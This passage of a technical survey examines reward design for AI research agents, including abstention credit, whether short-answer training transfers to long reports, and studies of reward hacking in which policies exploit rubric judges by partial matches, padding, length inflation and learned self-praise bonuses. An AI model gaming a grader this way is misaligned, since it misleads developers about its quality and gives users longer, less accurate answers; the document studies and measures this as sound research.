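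General ability doesn't seem to solve the problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks on which an agent should act with tasks on which it should hold back. The best of 17 leading models achieved 59.5% paired accuracy on this benchmark, according to *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026). That study also gave models questions with unknowable answers. Some models never committed to an answer while others always did, with no clear relation to capability.

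### Remedies for reports

None of these abstention experiments trained an agent on a judge's grades for research reports. Applying their methods to reports raises another problem, because an agent writing a report can leave the subject out, an option that a short-answer agent, which must answer or abstain, doesn't have. The table compares expected rewards for a guess with a 30% chance of being true, when the judge misses 20% of false claims.

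| Reward | Say nothing | Document a failed search | State the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence criterion alone | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| With a penalty of 1 for a caught false claim | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| With credit of 0.5 for a documented failed search | 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| With both | 0 | 0.50 | −0.12 |

The penalty and the credit work better together. The penalty alone makes the guess score lower than silence but doesn't raise an honest account above it. With the credit alone, a guess with a 40% chance of being true would earn 0.52, more than the honest account.

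Penalties are only useful if the judge can identify false claims. If nobody has published accident figures, the judge has no evidence that an invented figure is wrong. It could instead deduct points for any claim about accidents that the cited sources don't support. This is easier to check, but a strict judge may also penalise sound inferences.

An agent should get credit for a failed search only if there is evidence that it really searched. Software can confirm from the rollout that the agent made the queries it describes, but a judge has to decide whether they were any good. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) offers useful categories of error for this, including stopping too early, repeating a failed query and spending several steps on irrelevant pages. However, its evaluator compares each search with a known answer. Without one, it is much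 harder to tell whether an agent stopped too early or there was nothing to find.

The group condition from *BAPO* could partly replace the known answer. A judge would give credit for a documented failed search only if none of the eight reports met the criterion. This would discourage an agent from claiming that easily found information doesn't exist. But if the judge accepted even one invented finding, every honest report would lose its credit. If seven reports made independent false claims and the judge missed 20% of such claims, there would be a 79% chance that it accepted at least one.

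A reward could also depend on the reason given for the failure. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a refusal and a correct explanation of what is missing. In its example, a mathematics question leaves a variable undefined, and a good response identifies that variable. For the bus lanes, a criterion could require the report to state that accident counts from before and after 2015 are missing. Such a statement is more useful than a general disclaimer and harder to produce without understanding the question.

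Rewarding accurate statements of confidence could let an agent keep claims that are uncertain but useful. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence score to a whole medical report or to each sentence. When scoring each sentence, the model earns the logarithm of its stated confidence if the sentence is correct and the logarithm of one minus that confidence if it is wrong, averaged over the sentences. The expected score is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance of being correct. For a sentence with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% gives an expected score of −0.67, while stating 90% gives −0.98.

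An average like this can still encourage padding, because obvious statements made with 99% confidence score close to the maximum of zero. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests two other ways to combine confidence across claims: multiplying the values and taking the lowest. For 20 claims at 95% each, the product is 36% and the lowest value is 95%. If the claims are independent, the product is a sensible estimate of the probability that the whole report is correct, but it makes long reports score poorly. The lowest value ignores how many other claims could be wrong.

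Simply giving credit for cautious wording would be worse than either. Suppose "may well have doubled" gets full credit when true but loses only 0.2 when false. With a perfect judge, guessing then raises the expected reward whenever the claim has more than a 17% chance of being true. With a penalty of 1, that threshold would be 50%. The policy could then add "may" to every weak claim.

Even a good formula for rewarding stated confidence depends on the judge's verdicts. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the judge accepts every true claim and 20% of false ones. The judge will then accept the claim 60% of the time, so a logarithmic reward based on its verdicts would train the agent to state 60% confidence instead of 50%.

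## From short answers to long reports

A developer could avoid many problems with judges by not training on reports at all. Most open research agents learn through short-answer training, which is reinforcement learning on search questions that rewards the agent when a brief answer, such as a name or a number, matches a stored one. The hope, or transfer claim, is that this training also makes an agent's reports better than they were before.

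Researchers disagree about whether training on short-answer questions prepares agents for long-form research tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CaRR, call these questions "an effective proxy" for open research tasks, because both require long searches for information. Shao and colleagues write that training on such questions "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks".

### What a short-answer reward trains

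Suppose an agent is asked how long a rush-hour bus journey took after the bus lanes opened, and the stored answer is 26 minutes. The table compares this question with the full report on the lanes.

| Skill | Short question | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The agent needs one page with the journey time | It needs pages on buses, cars and cyclists |
| Verifying | A check pays only if it changes the answer | Every claim can be wrong separately |
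| Selecting | One figure is enough | Many true facts compete for space |
| Synthesising | The agent may have to link several clues | It has to weigh gains for passengers against losses for drivers |
| Citing | A correct answer needs no source | Readers need a source for each claim |
| Writing at length | Extra text earns nothing | The user wants the text itself |

The reward most directly trains the agent to find information. It encourages verifying, selecting and synthesising that information only to the extent that doing so helps the agent reach the right answer, and it gives no credit for citing sources or writing at length.

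Agents can even get worse at verifying during training. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents only for correct answers, the number of tool calls fell, rose slightly and then kept falling, as the agents learned to answer from the last few clues. With CaRR, which also gives credit for clues that the cited pages support, the number fell at first and then kept rising.

A developer can add rewards for other skills while still training on short-answer questions. In *AGENTICRAG-R1*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on questions that take several steps to answer. A large reward model graded whether each search found relevant material and whether the agent was right to summarise or discard parts of its memory. Removing these two grades lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average F1 on seven question sets from 33.6 to 19.9.

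That drop to 19.9 exaggerates the weakness of a plain answer reward, because Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer, scored 30.2 in the same comparison. The score is probably that low because an agent with extra memory actions needs some reward for using them well. Jiang and colleagues name report generation as a use for their method, but these seven tests all have short answers.

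### How short-answer agents score on reports

Shao and colleagues ran several open agents on the four report benchmarks they used for DR Tulu. Search-R1, ASearcher, WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch had all been trained mainly on short answers. The table's last column excludes ScholarQA-CS2, where citations make up half the score.

| Model | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average | Average of the last three |
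|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B with results from one search | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
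| DR Tulu after SFT | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 48.5 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 58.0 |

The main evidence against transfer is that Search-R1 and ASearcher both did much worse than a model with no search training. Search-R1 scored 9.5 on DeepResearch Bench, which means the judge gave its reports roughly a tenth of the marks it gave the reference reports.

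Weak searching doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues applied the Search-R1 method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which then averaged 34.1 on their short-answer tests. The same model scored 31.0 when a prompt simply told it to reason and search. (The paper prints an average of 26.9 for Search-R1, but the seven scores average 34.1.)

WebExplorer and Tongyi are evidence that training on short answers can improve long reports, because both beat the untrained model by a wide margin. But all four agents trained mainly on short answers, so that training alone can't explain why their scores range from 10.3 to 50.0.

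### What confounds the comparison

The agents started from different models. Search-R1 and ASearcher have 7 billion parameters, so neither can have started from Qwen3-8B, the untrained model in the table. WebExplorer is the same size as Qwen3-8B. If it started from that model, its training added 12.5 points over Qwen3-8B using DR Tulu's tools, but only 7.9 over Qwen3-8B using a single search. Tongyi is almost four times as large as Qwen3-8B, and the comparison has no untrained model of its size and type.

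Prompts and software also strongly affect scores. Shao and colleagues asked every agent for a full report and mostly ran each one with its own software and default settings. For WebExplorer and Tongyi, they replaced the model that summarises web pages with Qwen3-8B, which may have lowered their scores.

The 32-billion-parameter version of WebThinker, another open agent, averaged 28.9 in its default mode and 50.2 in report mode, where the same model follows a fixed sequence of steps for writing reports. This 21.3-point gain required no further training and is larger than the 17-point gap between Search-R1 and untrained Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools. A low score can therefore come from a model that has the necessary skills but runs in software designed for short answers.

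Systems designed for reports have the opposite problem. When Shao and colleagues asked Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed pipeline for literature reviews, to name two scientists in fewer than ten words, it named them but wrote two sentences with citations. The researchers left such systems out of the short-answer tests because the systems couldn't follow the instruction to give only the answer. They kept short-answer agents in the report tests, even though some may have struggled to write long reports.

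Citations distort the averages further. The open agents cite nothing, so they score 0 on two of the four equally weighted measures in ScholarQA-CS2 and can't score above 50 overall. Tongyi scores 46.5, which implies an average of 93 on the other two measures, which cover the report's content. Without its citation scores, DR Tulu averages about 86 after SFT and 96 after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi on this benchmark therefore comes from citations.

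Without ScholarQA-CS2, DR Tulu's average lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8, and Tongyi moves ahead of the SFT version of DR Tulu. A report without sources is still a serious failure for a user. But the agents got those zeros on something nobody had trained them to do, and the zeros don't show whether skill at finding information carries over.

Citations can't explain the low scores of Search-R1 and ASearcher, which also trail the untrained model on the other three benchmarks. The starting model and the output format are still the most likely alternative explanations for their results.

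### Changing only the reward

Zhang and colleagues ran a much cleaner test. They trained models of two sizes on 2,234 short-answer questions, starting from the same SFT version of each model and changing only the reward. None of the training tasks required a report. The researchers then tested every version on DeepResearch Bench.

Besides the answer-only reward and CaRR, they tried E-GRPO, which gives a wrong answer partial credit if the agent identified some of the people, places or things along the way. The table's short-answer scores are averages over BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. The agents could work with up to 64,000 tokens of text during reinforcement learning, and were tested with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

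| Model and reward | Short answers, 64,000 tokens | Short answers, 128,000 tokens | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 33.8 |
| 4B, answer only | 27.8 | 28.7 | 34.8 |
| 4B, E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| 4B, CaRR | 32.8 | 36.6 | 37.5 |
| 30B, SFT only | 29.3 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| 30B, answer only | 35.6 | 37.0 | 39.3 |
| 30B, E-GRPO | 33.7 | 38.4 | 36.1 |
| 30B, CaRR | 38.2 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

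Training with the answer-only reward improved report scores by 1.0 point at 4B and 1.8 points at 30B (from 37.51 to 39.30). This directly supports the transfer claim because it compares the same agent before and after training. CaRR improved scores more, by 3.7 points over SFT at 4B and 4.5 points at 30B (to 41.99).

The gains were also larger for insight and comprehensiveness, which better searching should improve, than for following instructions. For the 30B model, the answer-only reward added 2.8 points for insight, 1.8 for comprehensiveness and 0.9 for following instructions. CaRR added 7.0, 5.5 and 1.7 points, respectively.

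However, better short-answer scores didn't guarantee better reports. E-GRPO raised the larger model's short-answer scores at both limits, but its reports got worse on all four dimensions. At the larger limit, the answer-only reward slightly lowered short-answer scores but improved reports. A developer who chose a reward by its short-answer scores could therefore pick the wrong one for reports.

Each score comes from one trained model and 100 report tasks, so gains of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance. CaRR's advantage is more convincing because it appears at both sizes and on every dimension. These scores don't measure whether citations support the claims, so they can't show whether CaRR's reward for evidence produced better-supported reports.

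The format of the training answers may also have helped. All these agents wrote an explanation with citations before giving the final answer, so their training included a little of what a report requires. An agent that learns to return only a name might transfer less well to reports. CaRR relies on a judge to check the evidence, so its extra gain shows that short questions can be useful for training but does not show that an automatic check is enough.

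### Search training followed by report training

A developer can also train on short answers first and reports later. Lv and colleagues trained two models with the same judged reward for reports, in an ordinary search-then-write loop. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model, improved from 35.0 to 41.0 on DeepResearch Bench. Tongyi, which had already learned to use tools, improved from 40.5 to 45.2.

Tongyi led by 5.5 points before the judged training on reports and by 4.2 points afterwards. It therefore kept most of its advantage, which would fit with search training building a skill that the judged training doesn't fully replace. In the multi-agent workflow, the final gap was smaller, at 2.1 points (49.3 against 47.2).

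The starting scores may not be comparable, because Tongyi's 40.5 may come from a different set-up. That score and its four component scores match the leaderboard result that Zhang and colleagues quote. The final scores are safer to compare, but Tongyi's earlier training differed in other ways besides its use of short answers.

### From reports back to short answers

Transfer may also work in the other direction. Reinforcement learning for DR Tulu used only long-form questions, but Shao and colleagues found that the agent also improved on short-form ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 judged correct.

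| Model | SimpleQA | 2Wiki | WebWalkerQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 70.5 | 44.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| DR Tulu after SFT | 75.5 | 66.5 | 31.9 | 58.0 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 68.9 | 39.0 | 61.3 |

WebWalkerQA, which requires an agent to navigate websites, accounts for over 70% of the improvement. The gain on SimpleQA is only 0.4 points, or about four of the 1,000 sampled questions. This suggests that training on reports helped mainly with longer searches.

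But the agent had already practised short answers during SFT. About 5,800 of the 16,000 examples were short-answer tasks, including 1,438 from WebWalkerSilver, a training set related to WebWalkerQA. Reinforcement learning on reports may have strengthened a skill the agent learned in SFT, so the result doesn't show that the agent would have learned it from reports alone.

### Mixing both in supervised fine-tuning

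Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of removing each kind of SFT example. Removing the long-form examples substantially lowered scores on all the report benchmarks. Those scores were largely unchanged when the short-answer examples were removed, but scores on short-answer tests such as 2Wiki clearly fell.

The unequal numbers of examples probably don't explain this. Training on 5% of the full mixture, or about 800 examples, produced large gains on reports, and the gains mostly levelled off after 50%. Short-answer performance kept improving up to the full set. A model apparently needs relatively few examples to learn how to produce a report.

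This is good evidence against relying on short answers alone during SFT, where a model that copies only short answers will tend to write short answers. It is weaker evidence against doing so in reinforcement learning, because the policy can improve its searches while keeping a report format it learned earlier.

The practical choice also isn't limited to one kind of task, as OpenAI's mixture of checkable and open-ended training tasks shows.

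### Which position is better supported

The evidence favours limited transfer, in which short-answer training can improve the research behind a report. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing transfers. The very low scores of Search-R1 and ASearcher show that some short-answer agents write terrible reports, but their starting models and formats also differed, so the scores don't show that the training was the cause.

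The phrase "effective proxy" is too strong, because the answer-only reward improved reports by less than 2 points and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a matching agent on reports for comparison. On the same benchmark, the judged reward used by Lv and colleagues added 6.0 points to a model of similar size. That model started from a lower score and learned from different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. It is consistent with the first table, since a short-answer reward leaves out many of the skills a report needs.

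A controlled experiment could settle most of this. It would start with one SFT model that can already write both short answers and cited reports. Researchers would then derive pairs of training questions from the same documents. The city's evaluation, for example, could supply a short question with the answer 26 minutes and a report question with a rubric. With equal computing budgets and the same search tools, they would train separate versions on:

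- short questions, with a reward for the correct answer
- short questions, with CaRR's additional reward for evidence
- report questions, with a judged rubric
- an equal mixture of short questions and report questions
- short questions, with random rewards

The random rewards would serve as a control, as they did for DR Tulu. Every version would need several training runs, and human specialists and judges from other model families would grade the reports.

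The test would also need more than 100 tasks. Suppose the difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is about 2 points either way, which is wider than the gain Zhang and colleagues measured for the answer-only reward. With 400 tasks, it is about 1 point either way.

Two further tests would measure searching and writing separately. In one, the same fixed model would write reports from the pages each agent had found. In the other, each agent would write a report from the same pages. If short-answer training improved only the first set of reports, developers could use it to teach searching and use judged rewards only for writing. If it matched report training on both tests, there would be a strong case that it is an effective proxy. If it improved neither set of reports, Shao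 and colleagues would be right.

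## Higher scores without better answers

A policy trained with a judge learns whatever raises the judge's grades, including behavior the developer never wanted. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. When the reward comes from a rubric, this can happen in two ways.

One is *judge error*, where the judge credits a criterion that the report doesn't meet. Suppose a criterion asks for a comparison of how the bus lanes affected passengers and drivers, and the judge accepts a report that covers only passengers. A better judge would solve this problem. The other is *omission*, where the judge is right about every criterion but the rubric leaves out something that matters. For example, neither of the bus-lane rubrics penalised the false claim that cycling accidents doubled, so even a perfect judge would let it pass.

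Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI designed a study to distinguish these failures. The model they trained answered medical and science questions without searching, so any conclusion about research agents is an inference.

### Two training judges and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. They trained the policy four times, using a weak judge and a strong judge in each subject, and kept all other settings the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used to supply rewards. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

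A *reference panel* is a group of stronger judges from several model families that checks the training judge but never supplies rewards. This panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It graded the same answers as the training judge, with the same rubrics and instructions, so any difference in score came from the judges' verdicts.

The table shows how the two training judges compared with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy.

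| Judge and subject | Agrees with panel (%) | Credits what the panel rejects (%) | Rejects what the panel credits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates. But each row adds up to 100, apart from rounding, so the figures are shares of all judgements. A false-positive rate is normally the share of unmet criteria that a judge marks as met, which is higher. If 30% of criteria are met, roughly what the panel found for the untrained policy in medicine, the weak judge's false-positive rate is 10.3/70, or about 15%, instead of 10.3%.

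For training, the share of the judge's credits that are wrong matters more. On the same assumption, the weak judge would credit 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5% of all criteria. About 31% of those credits (10.3/33.5) would be wrong, even before the policy had learned anything about the judge.

### The exploitation rate

To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy every 25 steps on 300 questions per subject. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge accepted at this test but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these credits, by weight, that the panel rejects unanimously:

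exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by all three panel members / weight of all new credits

Suppose a policy gains three new credits with weights 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. If even one panel member accepts that credit, the rate is zero.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
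| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The 65% covers only the credits gained since the previous test, so it doesn't mean that most of the reward was undeserved. The rate can also rise without any increase in errors. Suppose that between two tests the judge's mistakes produce 12 undeserved new credits, while the policy earns 18 deserved ones. With equal weights, the rate is 12/30, or 40%. If learning then slows and the policy earns only 6 deserved credits alongside another 12 undeserved ones, the rate rises to 12/18, or 67%.

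Other results show a decline as well as a slowdown. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or close to the end of training. HealthBench scores, from another grader, GPT-4.1, peaked at 29.3 at step 200 and fell to 27.7 by step 450. (The paper says this drop was 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores imply 19%.) With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

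Even with the weak judge, the policy kept most of its improvement. Its HealthBench score was 21.4 before training, so a developer who used GPT-4o-mini would still have ended up with a better model by this measure. But the developer could not have told from the training reward that the last 250 steps were making the model worse.

More capable policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both reached higher panel rewards, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

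A judge that is right most of the time can still mislead a policy. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it. Random errors mostly slow learning, because nothing the policy does makes them more likely. But if a judge regularly accepts half-met criteria, the policy can learn to meet only half of each one.

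The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, a score that weights met and unmet criteria equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been deserved.

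GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so it was also less accurate by the experts' standard, which makes the results for the weak judge more reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but the rates are lower bounds only if those rejections are correct. Also, the experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 models, not by a policy trained against a judge.

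### How judges give undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each one, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three failure modes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure mode | Share (%) | Criterion | Text that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the criterion is met | 36.0 | Gives the change in journey times for both buses and cars | "Rush-hour bus journeys fell from 30 minutes to 26." |
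| The judge treats something implied as if it were stated | 34.6 | Explains that car journeys slowed because drivers lost a lane | "Buses now have a lane of their own, and car journeys take longer." |
| The text is on the right topic but makes a different claim | 29.4 | States that journey times outside the rush hour did not change | "The evaluation also covered journeys outside the rush hour." |

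The judge had instructions to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Even so, its most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting a criterion when the answer lacked one of those parts.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of failure modes was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these failure modes are basic limits of checking text against a rubric. The similarity could also come from the rubrics, which had the same source in every run, or from GPT-5.4, which described all the errors and was part of the panel that identified them.

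*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides similar evidence from three training runs instead of one. Its policy learned from a judge in ByteDance's Doubao family. Another Doubao model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded its medical answers on the physician-written criteria. The Doubao model accepted, but DeepSeek rejected, 27.5% of the criteria before training and 44% to 46% after. *Rubric Dropout* tracks a similar share, using a training judge and a stronger judge from another family.

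These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a single weakness in a judge, because real judges have many at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added weaknesses on purpose, giving Qwen3-4B an extra reward of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They recorded the judge's ordinary grade separately to see whether the model was improving or only collecting the bonus.

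In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The ordinary grade then levelled off or fell. Before training on health conversations, the policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the remaining two settings, the policy never exploited the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

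The policy found a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. If this also holds for reports, a policy would discover a judge's bias toward headings more easily than a bias toward self-praise, because good reports often have headings. The experiment is strong evidence that a bias in the judge can cause reward hacking. It doesn't show how much damage ordinary judges do, because few would have a bias as large and consistent as an automatic bonus of 0.5.

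### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy. The policy first receives a question together with its rubric and writes ten answers. Software then calculates how probable the policy finds the words of each answer, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it:

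gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the two averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. If the first later rises to −1.0 and the second stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the policy has become more likely to write answers that follow the rubric when it isn't given the rubric.

In the weak-judge runs, the gap moved towards zero and then levelled off or widened again at about the time the panel's reward stopped rising. The correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was at least 0.91 in every run. For the three sizes of policy in the weak-judge medical setting, stopping training when the gap was smallest would have given a panel reward within 0.13% of the best. Stopping when the training reward was highest would have given a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. The gap was therefore a good guide to when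 to stop, although stopping late would have lost little reward here.

The comparison cannot detect problems that the rubric omits, because the answers it uses as a standard are written from that rubric. If those answers are long-winded or contain false claims that no criterion covers, a policy that moves closer to them will appear to be improving.

The measure would also need changes for research agents. A rubric that includes the figure of 26 minutes reveals a result the agent is supposed to find by searching. Even in the original study, the panel gave the untrained policy's medical answers an average of 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric, about twice the weak-judge run's highest score without it.

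### When the rubric is incomplete

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained policy's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel judged each pair both with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it.

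The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal. When judging without a rubric, they also scored each answer from 1 to 7 for several kinds of quality. The last column shows the changes Mahmoud and colleagues found when they repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
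| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall quality but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

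Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because of what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6%. Almost half of the total weight was for including specific statements. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way it could be misleading, bloated or wrong.

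During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change raised the rubric score by about 13.4 points and the second lowered it by 0.2. If the trained policy had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still scored well above its level before training.

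A policy can exploit this imbalance by writing more. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found that answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive more directly by editing the untrained policy's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculating the reward. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes mean little.

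| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name another relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The needless test is a clear case of omission, because no criterion forbade it. The deleted advice reflects a problem with summing scores across many criteria, which gives each one little weight.

Similarly, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that in training for chat, science and medicine, the total rubric score rose while the scores for some aspects of quality fell. They attribute this partly to aspects the rubrics leave out and partly to uneven coverage, which leads the policy to favour the aspects with the most criteria, sometimes at the expense of others the rubric mentions.

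### How much the reversal proves

In this study, judges without a rubric still had instructions, and these favoured short answers. The score for factual correctness depended on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more false claims. Suppose one answer makes 20 claims and gets 2 wrong, and another makes 50 and gets 5 wrong. Both have an error rate of 10%, but the longer answer could score 4 points lower. The instructions also told judges to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, fully accurate answer.

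Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed no link to the number of criteria met (−0.01). The drop in factual correctness therefore doesn't show that individual claims became less reliable. Counting errors is still a reasonable standard for medical advice, since a single false claim can harm a patient however many true ones surround it.

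The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy in 407 of 718 comparisons (57%), compared with 355 of 432 (82%) on the original questions. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, but the rubrics can't explain these judges' preferences because the judges never saw them and the policy hadn't trained on them. Length is a more likely reason, since answers became 1.7 times as long on HealthBench and 2.8 times as long on the original questions.

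Other judges and subjects can give quite different results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each model chose the untrained policy's answer, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
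| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse and the writing better after training. They disagreed almost completely on science, and the comparison doesn't show which was right. The three members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with one another, each preferring the untrained policy on 68% to 73% of the medical questions. But they all followed the same instructions, and no people took part in that comparison.

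The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence about presence criteria is correlational, because they didn't retrain the policy with different weights or extra absence criteria. The rival explanation is that summing the criteria lets minor points make up for a serious failure, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered some of the lost appropriateness by replacing the sum.

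The same work also tested whether a missing criterion explained the loss. It added one heavily weighted criterion, on whether the answer was direct, kept to the question and suited the user, and still added up the results. This raised appropriateness after training by 8.2 points, recovering about 29% of the loss, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. Length alone explains little, because a tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about 1 point.

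Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals account for variation in the test questions but not between training runs. Exploitation rose with a weak judge in both subjects and at all three policy sizes, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the reversal is less certain.

### What to expect with research reports

According to Gupta and Joshi's review of work up to September 2026, nobody has studied errors in checking agents' work during training. The available evidence on research reports comes from evaluations of agents that had not trained against the judge.

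That evidence suggests judge error will carry over. *Autorubric* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three commercial research agents on 931 criteria, and the two judges agreed only moderately on individual criteria. If two capable judges often disagree about whether a report meets a criterion, at least one must often be wrong, and a policy could exploit those errors.

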